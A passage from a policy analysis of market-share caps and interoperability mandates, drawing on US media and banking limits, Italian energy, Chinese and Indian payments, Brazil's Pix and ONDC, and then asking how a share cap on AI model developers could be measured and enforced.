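In 2008 the FCC recalculated the cap, this time assuming that only one company would refuse to carry a channel. It also changed its other assumptions, so that a channel now needed 19.03 million of 96 million subscribers and would reach only 27.42% of those available. The open field came to about 72%, which the FCC rounded to 70%, so the cap was again 30%. If the FCC had kept its earlier assumption that a channel would reach half of the available subscribers, the same formula would have given a cap of about 60%.

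In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit noted that the FCC had arrived at the same cap as before. The court struck it down, mainly because the FCC had again failed to account properly for satellite television. Satellite companies' share of subscribers had risen from 18% to 33% in six years, and almost half of their customers had switched from cable. A channel that one cable company rejected could increasingly reach viewers another way. The court added that antitrust law would still protect competition without the cap.

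American courts treat cable companies as speakers with constitutional rights, so the FCC needed strong evidence to limit their audience. A payment app would struggle to claim those rights, though a company whose product generates text might try. The weakness in the FCC's arithmetic matters outside the media too, because any regulator that has to defend a cap in court needs a reason for the number. NPCI's 2020 circular gave no calculation for its own 30% cap.

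The limit may still have discouraged acquisitions. Comcast, the largest cable company, had only about 25% of subscribers in 2009, according to Next TV's *Court Rejects 30% Cap*. But one of its executives told the court that it would have seriously pursued a particular deal without the cap. In 2014, five years after the cap ended, Comcast offered to sell systems with about three million subscribers to keep its share below 30% after its proposed purchase of Time Warner Cable. It abandoned the purchase in 2015 when regulators opposed it on other grounds.

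### The television cap and its repeal

American limits on television ownership are even older. The FCC allowed each owner three stations in 1941 and twelve by 1984. In 1985 it also barred owners from reaching more than 25% of the country's television households, a limit Congress raised to 35% in 1996. According to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order repealing the cap, the FCC raised the limit to 45% in 2003 and Congress lowered it to 39% the next year.

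Politics explains better than economics why Congress capped a broadcaster's reach at 39% of households. Viacom, which owned CBS, already reached just under 39%, and News Corporation, which owned Fox, reached just under 38%, so the cap let both companies keep all their stations.

The television cap counts every household in each market where an owner has a station, not just those that watch. Households in markets where the owner's station is on an ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channel count half, because analogue UHF signals reached fewer homes. Suppose a company has UHF stations in markets with 50% of the country's households and other stations in markets with another 10%. The company reaches 60% of households, but the FCC counts 35%, so the company complies with the cap.

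Digital broadcasting removed the technical reason for this discount in 2009. The FCC abolished it in 2016 and restored it in 2017, so an owner with only UHF stations can still reach 78% of households under a 39% cap. Broadcasters object that the measure exaggerates their importance, since even in prime time fewer than 10% of Americans are watching a broadcast station at any given minute. Both the discount and the low viewership make household reach a poor measure of an owner's influence, even though regulators can count households precisely.

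The cap has been easy to apply because the FCC must approve every transfer of a station's licence. It calculates the buyer's reach at that point and can refuse the deal without any viewer losing a channel. But the FCC can also waive the cap, as its staff did in March 2026 so that Nexstar could buy a rival, Tegna. Johnson (2026) reported in *FCC Removes Key Limit On Media Ownership* that the two companies together have around 260 stations covering 80% of the country.

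On 6 August the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap. It will judge large deals case by case once the repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027, according to the Federal Register (2026). The FCC argues that viewers now have many other sources of video, and that national reach may be a poor measure of a station owner's market power.

Opponents say the decision belonged to Congress. A coalition of unions and non-profits asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the repeal (Butts 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Trade groups for pay-TV companies filed challenges in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). These companies pay station owners to carry the owners' channels, and expect larger owners to charge more.

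The legal dispute is over whether Congress's 2004 legislation lets the FCC change the cap. The Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026) argues that Congress fixed the cap at 39% and removed any means for the FCC to change it. The FCC replies that Congress only told it to "modify its rules", which leaves it free to modify them again. It also cites a 2002 ruling on the earlier 35% cap, in which the D.C. Circuit said that Congress could have written the number into the statute if it had wanted to prevent the FCC from changing it.

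NPCI wrote the volume cap and can postpone it with a circular. A legislature could make a cap harder to postpone by putting the number in a law, but the American dispute shows that the legislature would also have to specify who may change the number.

For now, antitrust law is restraining Nexstar more than the cap did. Thirteen states and the satellite company DirecTV sued to stop the merger, and a judge ordered Nexstar to run Tegna separately in the meantime. The Ninth Circuit heard Nexstar's appeal on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*), and the trial is scheduled for July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*). A fixed cap avoids this kind of slow litigation, as supporters of caps say, but only while the regulator is willing to apply it.

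### How banks grew past a 10% limit

Of the three industries, American banking has the clearest distinction between acquisitions, which the law caps, and a bank's own growth, which it does not. Under the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, a bank generally may not buy a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a similar limit on acquisitions, based on 10% of the financial industry's total liabilities, and extended the deposit limit to purchases of savings institutions, which had been exempt.

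A bank with 8% of deposits therefore cannot buy one with 3%, but it can reach 11% by opening accounts. Bank of America came close to the 10% cap in 2004, when buying FleetBoston raised its share to just under 10%. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have both since passed 10%, and neither has had to turn depositors away.

The limit also has an exception for failing banks. In May 2023 JPMorgan bought most of First Republic, a collapsed Californian bank, although JPMorgan already held more than 10% of deposits. The government wanted a buyer that could take over quickly and cheaply, and the largest banks can often do this best. The exception makes sense in a crisis, but it lets the biggest banks grow when regulators have the most reason to worry about their size.

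The 10% limit has lasted partly because it places little burden on regulators or banks. Regulators already review bank mergers and collect deposit figures, and a bank that cannot complete a purchase keeps its existing customers. If India had copied this rule, NPCI could have enforced it from the start, but it would have had almost no effect on PhonePe and Google Pay, which grew mainly by signing up users.

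Regulators can also restrict a bank's own growth. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The limit lasted until June 2025. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo stayed just under its limit. At JPMorgan's growth rate, Wells Fargo would have reached roughly $3.1 trillion.

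The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth was a punishment for one bank rather than a market share cap, but it is the best counterexample to the idea that regulators cannot hold back a firm's growth. The Federal Reserve had proof of misconduct and supervised the bank closely. Wells Fargo could also choose how to comply. It could turn away large corporate deposits or sell assets while still opening ordinary accounts. A sign-up freeze gives PhonePe no such choice because it stops every new user.

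### How Italy shrank Enel but not Eni's supply

Italy went further than the United States and made a dominant company shrink. Under a 1999 decree opening up the electricity market, no company could produce or import more than 50% of the country's electricity from 2003 onward. The decree also required Enel, the former monopoly, to sell at least 15,000 megawatts of generating capacity by then. Enel put power stations into three new companies, Eurogen, Elettrogen and Interpower, and sold the companies to competing groups.

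Enel complied, and by the end of the decade its share of generation was below a third. A power station is unusually easy to transfer, because the new owner can run it the next day and the households that use its electricity need not do anything. PhonePe could not sell a fifth of its users in the same way, because each of them would have to set up another app. The Italian state was also Enel's majority shareholder at the time of the sales, so it could expect more cooperation from Enel than NPCI can from Walmart.

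Enel still had power over prices after the sales. In 2005 the Italian energy and competition authorities reported that in many hours parts of the country could not meet demand without Enel's remaining plants. A company with 40% of generation can charge very high prices if its competitors' plants are already running at full capacity.

The gas limit was easier to get around. From 2002 Eni could put no more than 75% of the gas Italy consumed into the national network, and the ceiling fell by two percentage points a year to 61%. But Eni's long-term contracts obliged it to pay for large amounts of foreign gas whether it took the gas or not. Eni sold some of that gas to other companies before the gas reached the Italian border, and they imported it under their own names.

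Suppose Italy used 100 units of gas and Eni had contracts for 85. Eni could sell ten units abroad to a company that imported them into Italy, and then report a share of 75% while remaining the original source of 85%. Such buyers competed with Eni for Italian customers, so the ceiling had some effect. But they depended on their largest competitor for supplies, and Italy's competition authority ruled in 2002 that Eni had abused its dominance by meeting the ceiling in a way that kept out independent importers.

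### China's abandoned thresholds

China considered share thresholds for its mobile payments market, which is much like India's. Alipay and WeChat Pay handle most mobile payments in China. China's central bank published draft rules on 20 January 2021, and the State Council issued the final version in December 2023, according to Quan, Zhu and colleagues (2023).

The draft let the central bank respond to high market shares but did not cap them. The central bank could ask the competition authority to issue a warning if one company had a third of the market for non-bank payments, two had half or three had three-fifths. At higher thresholds, starting at half of all electronic payments for a single company, the central bank could ask the authority to investigate whether a company was dominant. It could then recommend remedies, including breaking the company up.

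Whether a company reached the higher thresholds depended heavily on what the regulator counted. In 2020 non-bank companies handled roughly a tenth of China's electronic payments by value but more than three-quarters by number. Neither Alipay nor WeChat Pay could have come near half of the market if the central bank had counted value, but one of them might have if it had counted the number of payments, as NPCI does.

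The final regulations, in force since May 2024, left out the thresholds and relied on general competition law. That law already presumes that a company with half of a market is dominant, so the higher thresholds may have seemed redundant. Chinese regulators had also disciplined the largest company without them, forcing Alipay's owner, Ant Group, to restructure and fining it about $1 billion in 2023. The thresholds never took effect, so they offer no evidence about how well such a system would work.

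### What made enforcement easier

These cases are too few and too different to support a general rule, but they suggest that enforcement is easier when a regulator can block a transaction. The FCC and the banking agencies could stop a company from growing by withholding approval of a deal, whereas NPCI has no deal to block. Enforcement is also easier when a company can sell assets without disturbing customers, as Enel did with its power stations.

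A clear unit of measurement is useful but not enough to make a cap work. NPCI has precise figures for UPI but has not enforced its cap. Eni's regulator did enforce a precise number, but Eni met it through sales at the border without giving up much control.

The limits that were easiest to enforce also restricted companies the least. A merger rule still lets a company become dominant by attracting customers. That would satisfy critics who object to penalising success, but not a government worried about outages.

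### Whether lower concentration helped anyone

The effects of these caps are hard to measure. The cable cap was suspended or under challenge for much of its history, so there is little to compare. Few American banks have ever come close to holding 10% of deposits. Italy opened a wholesale electricity exchange in 2004, soon after Enel's sales, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

Research on ownership gives some indirect evidence. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, examines the 2017 purchase of Bonten, a small group of television stations, by Sinclair, a much larger owner. It uses transcripts from 743 stations to compare the acquired stations with others in the same cities, before and after the purchase. The acquired stations increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics,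 and moved to the right. Viewership fell slightly, which suggests that the owner wanted the change more than the audience did.

The study supports the idea that large station owners can change what people see, but it is weaker evidence for the 39% cap, which did not prevent the purchase. A national cap would stop such a deal only if the buyer were already near it, though the effect on local news might be the same for a buyer of any size.

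Lower market shares do not guarantee more competition, as the history of British electricity suggests. During the 1990s the two largest generators in England and Wales, National Power and PowerGen, sold power stations under pressure from the regulator, and concentration fell. Andrew Sweeting, in *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995–2000* (2007), compared the prices at which generators offered electricity with their costs, and with the offers that would have earned each company the most given what its rivals did. He found that the generators nevertheless used their market power more in the late 1990s. Each could have earned more by charging less and selling more, which is consistent with the companies tacitly avoiding competition.

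## Whether shared standards and public rails have spread markets more widely

A network can gain many users without spreading them across more companies, though advocates of shared standards and public infrastructure often treat growth in a service as proof of competition. UPI processed 17.8 million transactions in its first financial year and 241.6 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Business Today's *UPI accounts for nearly half of global real time payments* (2026). PhonePe and Google Pay still start 77% of its payments.

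### What happened when two payment networks joined

The best evidence that interoperability increases use comes from *Integrating Fragmented Networks* (Copestake, Kirti and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The paper studies a large, unnamed Indian payment company whose customers could at first pay only one another. India's central bank then ordered such companies to make their digital wallets work with the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), and this one connected. In the month before it did, the two networks carried payments of similar total value.

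NPCI gave the researchers monthly totals for all UPI payments from April 2016 to September 2024, broken down by the payer's app and bank branch. The payment company supplied its own totals by district. The researchers used ATM withdrawals as a rough measure of cash spending.

Their mathematical model explains why connecting the networks should matter more in some places than others. Each person uses either cash or the one digital network that suits them. A network is worth 1 + κN to its users, where N is the share of the population they can pay through it and κ is the strength of the network effect. Cash is worth γy, where y is a person's liking for cash, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and γ sets the scale.

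Suppose a share x of people prefer network A and the rest prefer B. While the networks are separate, A's users can pay only each other. If everyone in A's group with a liking for cash below ŷ pays digitally, A has xŷ users. The person exactly at ŷ finds cash and A equally good, so

1 + κxŷ = γŷ, which gives ŷ = 1 / (γ − κx)

For B, 1 − x replaces x. Once the networks join, all digital payers can reach one another, and ŷ rises to 1 / (γ − κ) in both groups. The table uses illustrative values of γ = 2 and κ = 0.8.

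| People who prefer A | Population paying digitally, before and after joining | Increase | A's share of digital users, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5%, then 83.3% | 10% | 6.9%, then 10% |
| 30% | 65.7%, then 83.3% | 27% | 26%, then 30% |
| 50% | 62.5%, then 83.3% | 33% | 50%, then 50% |

Connecting two networks helps most when users are evenly split between them, because each half gains access to the other. If nearly everyone already uses one network, connecting them gives most users few new people to reach.

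Copestake and colleagues tested this prediction by measuring how fragmented each district was before the networks joined, using the smaller network's share of digital payments by value. This share can range from zero to 50%, and in the median district it was only 7.4%. They compared districts above the median with those below it in the same state, from six months before the networks joined to a year after, and controlled for how much each district already used digital payments. The two groups had followed similar trends before the networks joined.

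After the networks joined, monthly payments to merchants grew by 8.3 rupees more per person in the fragmented districts than in the others. That is 93% of what people in the fragmented districts had previously paid digitally. Both the company's app and the other UPI apps gained, and new users accounted for about three-quarters of the difference.

Fragmented districts might have grown faster for some other reason, such as their larger populations. Comparing districts of similar population gave an estimate of 7.0 rupees. Another check used each district's distance from the eight places where the company had signed up the most merchants by September 2016, before anyone could have known that the networks would join. That check gave an estimate of 17.8 rupees, but with a much wider margin of error.

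These comparisons show that fragmented districts gained more than others, but not how much the whole country gained. To estimate that, Copestake and colleagues assumed that the least fragmented tenth of districts gained nothing, and counted any faster growth elsewhere as the effect of joining. On that basis, joining the networks raised digital payments to merchants by 59% over the following year, from about 17 rupees per person a month to about 27. Dividing the districts into more or fewer groups gives estimates between 40% and 65%.

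The assumption probably makes the estimate too low, since even people in the least fragmented districts could now pay more people elsewhere. The percentage is also large partly because digital payment use was so low at the time. The estimate is good evidence that connecting young networks attracts users, but it doesn't mean that connecting two mature ones would raise use by half.

### What the study shows about app shares

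The study measures adoption and does not estimate any effect on concentration, but the last column of the table shows what its model implies about it. When the networks are separate, the smaller one, Network A, has two disadvantages, because fewer people prefer it and those who do can reach fewer others. Joining the networks removes only the second disadvantage, so Network A's share rises from 6.9% to no more than 10%, the proportion of people who prefer it.

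A fully interoperable public network can have two dominant apps. Advertising, cashback or a sticker on a shop counter can lead 45% of users to choose PhonePe, and interoperability gives them no reason to choose a smaller app.

The apps have also rebuilt some of the advantages that UPI was supposed to remove. At first, many gave shops payment codes that only their own app could read, until the central bank banned the practice. Some then branded the shared codes so that customers would think they still needed a particular app. The largest apps also offer referral rewards that encourage payments between their own users.

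Copestake and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people still care which payment app those around them use. In about half of UPI payments, the payer and the recipient use the same app. If people paid each other at random, the chance of a match would be the sum of the squared market shares, or about 37% using the leaders' shares in October 2024. The gap could mean that friends and neighbours choose the same app, or that the leaders' shares among merchants differ from their shares among payers. But the two largest apps' user bases also became more regionally concentrated between 2018 and 2023, as one would expect if people were influenced by the apps used around them.

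### The World Bank's claim, layer by layer

The World Bank cites UPI as evidence that public alternatives can prevent concentration, but whether UPI did so depends on which part of the payment one looks at.

| Layer | Who supplies it | Effect of UPI on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Network | NPCI alone | Increased it, but under public rules |
| Bank accounts | Hundreds of banks | Unclear, since customers can keep their existing bank |
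| Payment apps | Over 200, with two far ahead | No clear reduction |

The World Bank could reply that India's market should be compared with what would have happened without UPI. In the IMF model, people all end up on the same network if they have no strong preference between separate ones. Without UPI, India might have had a private monopoly instead of two leading apps.

Events that began in late 2016 give this argument some support. The government abruptly withdrew most of the country's banknotes, and payments surged both on UPI and on the closed network that Copestake and colleagues studied. When cash returned, the closed network stopped growing, while UPI roughly tripled between March and October 2017. Users apparently preferred the open network, so a closed one might have struggled to dominate payments nationwide.

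In Toth and colleagues' simulation, however, concentration was higher with UPI than without it. China's Alipay and WeChat Pay grew as closed networks, and together they also came to handle most of the country's mobile payments. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Indians would rely on fewer payment companies if UPI did not exist.

### Why Pix helped smaller banks

Brazil's Pix and India's Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) are also public networks, but they differ from UPI in who had to join and how newcomers make money.

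| | UPI | Pix | ONDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it connects | Banks and payment apps | Banks and other payment firms | Shopping apps, sellers and couriers |
| Did the state make large firms join? | It made wallet companies join after the launch | Yes | No |
| What a newcomer can earn | Almost nothing from ordinary payments | Income from deposits and loans | Fees on orders |

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020 and required banks with more than 500,000 depositors to take part. *Instant Payment Systems and Competition for Deposits* (Sarkisyan, 2023) reports that joining was cheap for smaller banks and that 790 banks, over 95% of the total, joined within two months. By the second half of 2025, Pix carried 54.7% of Brazil's payment transactions, according to Monitor do Mercado.

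Pix also seems to have reduced concentration among banks. Large Brazilian banks had long paid savers less interest than small ones, but they offered more convenience. The average large bank had 23,550 cash machines, while the average small bank had 1,763. Pix gave customers of both the same instant payments, so moving to a small bank meant giving up less convenience.

Pix caught on faster where there were already many banks, so a simple comparison between places would be misleading. Sarkisyan used the timing of Covid-19 restrictions instead. Municipalities that had eased restrictions by September 2020 had more economic activity when Pix arrived in November, and so used it more. The method assumes that the earlier easing changed bank concentration in November only through Pix.

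Sarkisyan found that small banks gained deposits relative to large ones. In a town with five banks of equal size, an extra 1,000 reais (about $200) of Pix payments per person would reduce concentration within five months as much as adding a sixth equal bank, cutting the HHI from 2,000 to about 1,670. Small banks used their new appeal to lower their deposit rates slightly relative to large banks, so savers gave up some interest in return for the added convenience.

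The effect seems to depend on nearly every bank taking part. Only about 15% of banks offered Boleto, an older payment system, and later slides by Sarkisyan (2025) report that greater use of it shifted current-account and savings deposits, but not fixed-term deposits, towards large banks.

The main weakness is the assumption about Covid-19, because reopening might have changed where people banked in other ways, such as by letting them visit branches again. The deposit figures also come from branches, so they probably miss much of the growth of online banks. *Digital Payments and Monetary Policy Transmission* (Liang, Sampaio and Sarkisyan, 2024) also found that Pix reduced banks' market power, based on how closely banks followed changes in the central bank's interest rate. That study shares an author with the first, so it isn't fully independent support.

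National figures suggest that Pix added to a change already under way. Jornal do Tocantins reports that the five largest banks' share of money in current accounts fell by 2.8 percentage points in 2020, to 67%. Pix existed for only the last six weeks of that year.

The most visible winner is Nubank, an online bank that began with credit cards. It had 24% of Pix registrations in the first ten days, against 35% for all the established banks together, according to Euromoney's *Nubank wins early Pix battle as incumbent registrations falter*. By January 2026 it had 112 million customers, about 61% of Brazilian adults, and Nubank (2026) called itself the country's largest private financial institution by number of customers. Many of those customers also have accounts elsewhere, but a network that helps challengers can still help one of them become very large.

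Pix probably helped challengers more than UPI did because of how those challengers earn money. Brazilians usually pay through the app of the institution that holds their money, so an institution that wins a customer also gains deposits to lend. A UPI app never holds the money. This supports the NPCI chief executive's view that Indian payments are concentrated because newcomers lack income. The comparison is imperfect, since the Brazilian study measures bank deposits and the Indian figures measure app use. UPI may have helped small Indian banks in ways that app shares don't show.

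### ONDC's limited effect on online shopping

India's government launched ONDC in April 2022 to end private companies' dominance of online commerce, according to ThePrint's *Three yrs since launch, govt-backed e-commerce network ONDC is a tortoise*. Shoppers and shops on Amazon both deal with Amazon, whereas an ONDC shopper can use one company's app to buy from a shop listed by a second company, and a third company can deliver the order.

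ONDC, India's open commerce network, handled about 200,000 transactions in the year to March 2023 and 218 million in 2025–26, according to *ONDC passes 500 million transactions as India's open commerce network scales* (Calviño, 2026). That total includes taxi rides and train tickets as well as shopping.

Private delivery companies are much larger than ONDC. Blinkit, Zepto and Instamart are the three leading services that deliver groceries within minutes. Instamart handled 412 million orders in 2025–26, or 20.9% of the three companies' total, so together they delivered nearly two billion, about nine times ONDC's total number of transactions. Instamart's share had been 34.3% two years earlier, so Blinkit and Zepto's combined share rose from 66% to 79% while ONDC was expanding. The grocery figures come from Zepto's draft prospectus, as reported by Apparel Resources, and leave out smaller rivals.

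ONDC did better in restaurant deliveries for a time. In mid-2024 it estimated that its 60,000 daily food orders equalled 3% of the volume handled by Zomato and Swiggy, the two market leaders, according to Outlook Business' *ONDC Captures 3 Percent of Food Order Volumes from Zomato, Swiggy*. But Nandi and Gupta reported that most of ONDC's delivery orders came through a single app, Magicpin.

ONDC's clearest success is public transport. By September 2026, it handled over 500,000 metro and bus journeys a day, about 30% of those paid for online, according to Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026). A metro operator that connects once can sell through more than 40 apps. Passengers can therefore choose among many ticket sellers, though each city still has only one metro.

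Metro tickets are easy to sell on a shared network because they are the same whichever app sells them. Phones are harder to sell this way because they can arrive late or broken, and the app, the shop and the courier can then blame one another. LocalCircles' *ONDC losing steam* (2025), a survey of online shoppers, found that only 15% had ordered through ONDC in the previous year. About 54% found it cumbersome and 35% complained about customer service. AI models resemble phones more than tickets because their quality varies.

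ONDC also lacked the power that Brazil's central bank had over banks. Amazon and Flipkart have adopted its protocols, but they could choose how far to take part. ONDC's *Building Bharat's Digital Commerce Infrastructure* gives a partial list of active participants, which includes Flipkart's delivery arm, Ekart, but neither company's shopping app. A small shop that joins ONDC therefore can't expect to reach most of the people who shop on Amazon.

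An open network can help a large company enter a market that others dominate. *Flipkart Food Delivery* (Anshu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Flipkart was planning to start delivering restaurant meals in Bengaluru through ONDC. If it succeeds, food delivery will be less concentrated, but a company that already leads in online shopping will become more powerful.

ONDC's next attempt to compete with Blinkit and Zepto will use stock that local shops already hold, whereas those companies have to stock their own local warehouses. In a pilot planned for parts of Delhi in December 2026, ONDC will send each order for a phone or other electronic item to shops within four or five kilometres, and any shop with the item in stock can deliver it. Business Standard's *ONDC takes on quick commerce with NearU* (2026) reports that phones should arrive within four hours.

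### Mandates without public rails

A government can also order private companies to connect their networks instead of building a shared one itself. The companies then have to pay for infrastructure that helps their rivals, and may build less of it. Brunnermeier, Limodio and Spadavecchia, whose research Copestake and colleagues cite, found this in African mobile money, which people send through their phone company. Interoperability lowered fees, but it also reduced the phone companies' incentive to run masts, and network coverage fell. UPI largely avoided this problem because the shared system was already in place. AI developers pay for their own training, so a duty to share the results could similarly lead them to invest less in it.

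**Mobile numbers.** Number portability lets customers change phone company without changing their number. The United States introduced it for mobile phones in November 2003. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) compared the price plans American companies offered before and after. Average prices fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. Customers could therefore benefit without changing company, because the possibility of their leaving was enough to bring prices down.

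Concentration still increased. The FCC's average HHI for local mobile markets rose from about 2,150 in 2003 to 2,850 in 2008, as Cingular bought AT&T Wireless and Sprint merged with Nextel. India has had nationwide number portability since 2011, and customers had made more than a billion requests to switch by 2024. At the end of that year, Jio had about 40% of mobile subscriptions and Airtel about 33%, according to the Indian telecoms regulator. Easy switching helped Jio, which entered in 2016 with free calls and data, win customers from companies that later merged or closed.

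In 2016 Britain's competition authority found that only 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. It ordered the nine largest banks to let other authorised companies see a customer's account data and make payments from the account, if the customer agreed. The system, called open banking, began in January 2018 and had more than 15 million users by July 2025.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks' conduct, reported in January 2022 that the four largest banks' share of personal current accounts fell from 68% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while online challengers such as Monzo and Starling grew from about 1% to 8%. Some of the challengers' gains must therefore have come from smaller established banks.

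The figures don't show that open banking caused the change, although the timing fits. Monzo and Starling already had banking licences and attracted customers mainly through their own accounts and apps. Open banking also lets customers use a new company's budgeting tool or loan without moving their account, so it can increase competition for those services without changing the big banks' share of accounts.

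The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Meta since March 2024 to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask. The duty first covered messages and files sent between two people, and extends to group chats and later to calls. The first two services to connect to WhatsApp, BirdyChat and Haiket, did so only in November 2025, 20 months after the duty began. Signal and Threema, two better-known rivals, had declined because they feared connecting would weaken their users' privacy.

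WhatsApp users also have to turn the feature on. If Alice moves to BirdyChat and 5% of her 200 contacts have turned it on, she can reach ten of them from BirdyChat but still needs WhatsApp for the other 190. The IMF model predicts that connecting networks adds little use when almost everyone is already on the same one, as in much of Europe. The main benefit would have to come from letting people leave WhatsApp without losing touch with anyone, which is impossible while most of their contacts have the feature turned off.

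## What a cap on AI model developers would have to specify

Connecting rival services often doesn't reduce the leaders' market shares, so a government worried about concentration in AI might still want a cap. India's rule specifies what to count (payments), what total to divide by (all UPI payments over three months) and who can stop an app from adding users (NPCI). A law for model developers would have to specify the same things with much worse information.

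### What to count

The obvious units for measuring market share are users, revenue, compute and tokens. In a hypothetical country with four developers, A sells an expensive model to businesses, B runs a mostly free chatbot, C sells a cheap model, and D builds AI into office software.

| Developer | Users | Revenue | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | 22% | 36% |
| B | 60% | 28% | 25% | 29% |
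| C | 20% | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 13% | 25% |

Developer A would exceed a 30% cap on revenue or compute, but not one on users or tokens. A cap on users would restrain B instead, and a cap on tokens would restrain C. If the law applied to any developer above 30% on any of these measures, A, B and C would all have to turn people away, and D would get every new customer in the country.

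Real market shares can differ just as much depending on the measure. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes its customers' requests to many developers' models. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65% of spending on the gateway but handled only 29.8% of tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Under a 30% cap, Anthropic would have been just within the limit if share were measured by tokens, but at more than twice the limit if it were measured by spending.

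| Unit | Who holds the data | How a developer could lower its share |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers; outsiders can only estimate | Reach people through other companies' apps |
| Revenue | Developers, their auditors and tax authorities | Bundle the model with other services and book the income there |
| Tokens | Developers, clouds and gateways | Change how its software splits or stores text |
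| Compute | Data centre owners and chip sellers | Rent capacity abroad |

Tokens look most like UPI payments, because a computer counts them with every request. But Demirer and colleagues list four kinds that providers meter separately: the text a customer sends, the text the model writes, its intermediate reasoning, and stored text that it reuses. An agent that rereads a 50,000-token document 40 times processes two million tokens on one job. If the regulator left out stored text, the same job might count as little more than 50,000 tokens.

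OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. If a cap counted tokens, a developer's share would therefore depend heavily on how often software rereads its own work. It would also depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, since Chariot-1 can need far fewer tokens than OpenAI's method for the same Indian text.

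Revenue is harder to disguise because auditors check it, but a company's accounts may not separate its models from its other products. If the four developers together earn $1 billion a month and A earns $450 million of that, A could bring its share just under 30% by booking $215 million as income from cloud storage. A company that really sells cloud storage could do this more convincingly than one that sells only models, so the companies that already control more of the industry could avoid a revenue cap most easily.

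Outside estimates are too weak to support a legal limit. Vercel and Databricks, which runs another gateway, calculate spending from developers' list prices, so they miss negotiated discounts. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. A regulator would need the power to demand and audit developers' figures.

The best measure of market share is probably revenue for models that businesses buy and active users for consumer chatbots. A cap based only on revenue would not limit a developer that earns little, even if most people in the country used its chatbot. Compute is a better measure of a developer's capacity to build its next model than of how many people depend on the current one.

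The regulator must also choose the period over which to measure market share. Google's share of tokens on Vercel fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July. DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to 17% in one month while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). A regulator that acted on April's figures might have frozen Google's sign-ups after Google had lost its lead. Averaging over a year would avoid that mistake, but it would also delay action against a developer with a lasting lead.

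### What to divide by

A cap should limit a developer's share of one country's market, because a national regulator can demand data there and has its own residents to protect. A developer with 20% of the world market might have 70% in a small country, and a worldwide cap would miss that. The regulator should count each sale in the country where the customer works. If it used the invoice address instead, a bank in Mumbai could buy through its Singapore office, and the purchase would be missing from India's figures.

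Developers also use their own models. Suppose customers in the invented country use 200 trillion tokens a month, 44 trillion of them from A, and A's researchers use another 30 trillion. Counting the researchers' tokens would raise A's share from 22% to 32%. A cap meant to protect customers from outages or shared errors should exclude those tokens, since no customer depends on them. But it should count tokens used in a developer's own consumer products. Otherwise Google could put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine without adding to its share.

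India's rule has a similar problem with payments that bypass NPCI's central system, because app providers have to report those payments themselves. NPCI ignores any figures that arrive late, so an app could lower its measured share by missing the deadline. An AI regulator should instead use a high estimate for any developer that reports late.

Sales through cloud providers should count towards the market share of the developer that trained the model. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the regulator would have to add all four together, just as NPCI adds up an app's payments across its partner banks. One request can also pass through a coding tool, a gateway and a cloud before it reaches the model, so the regulator should count it only once, at the company that runs the model.

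Open-weight models make the total much harder to calculate. Someone who runs one on their own laptop sends no requests to any company, so Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter data does not include that use. Lee and colleagues call downloads an imperfect proxy for it. A downloaded copy might serve a whole company or sit unused.

Leaving out all open-weight models would distort the figures far more. Open-weight models from four large developers handled 36% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in July. Excluding them would have raised Anthropic's share from 30% to about 47%. By August, open-weight models had reached 56% of tokens there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

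A workable rule would count open-weight models that companies run for paying customers and exclude those that people run for themselves. This exclusion would make measured shares somewhat too high. The rule should assign hosted use to the company running the model, because the original developer cannot turn those customers away. If 20 companies ran the same model, the rule would treat them as 20 competitors even though they would all share its mistakes. A regulator mainly worried about shared errors would have to combine their shares and find a remedy other than a freeze.

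### Who could block new customers

Gateways such as OpenRouter are the closest thing AI has to NPCI's central system. OpenRouter (2026) said in August 2026 that it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models. It could refuse to connect new customers to a capped developer, but those customers could then go to the developer directly.

The large cloud providers handle more business, but they have conflicts of interest. Google sells access to Claude, has invested in Anthropic and develops a competing model. If Google had to enforce a cap on Anthropic, it would be deciding how many Claude customers to turn away.

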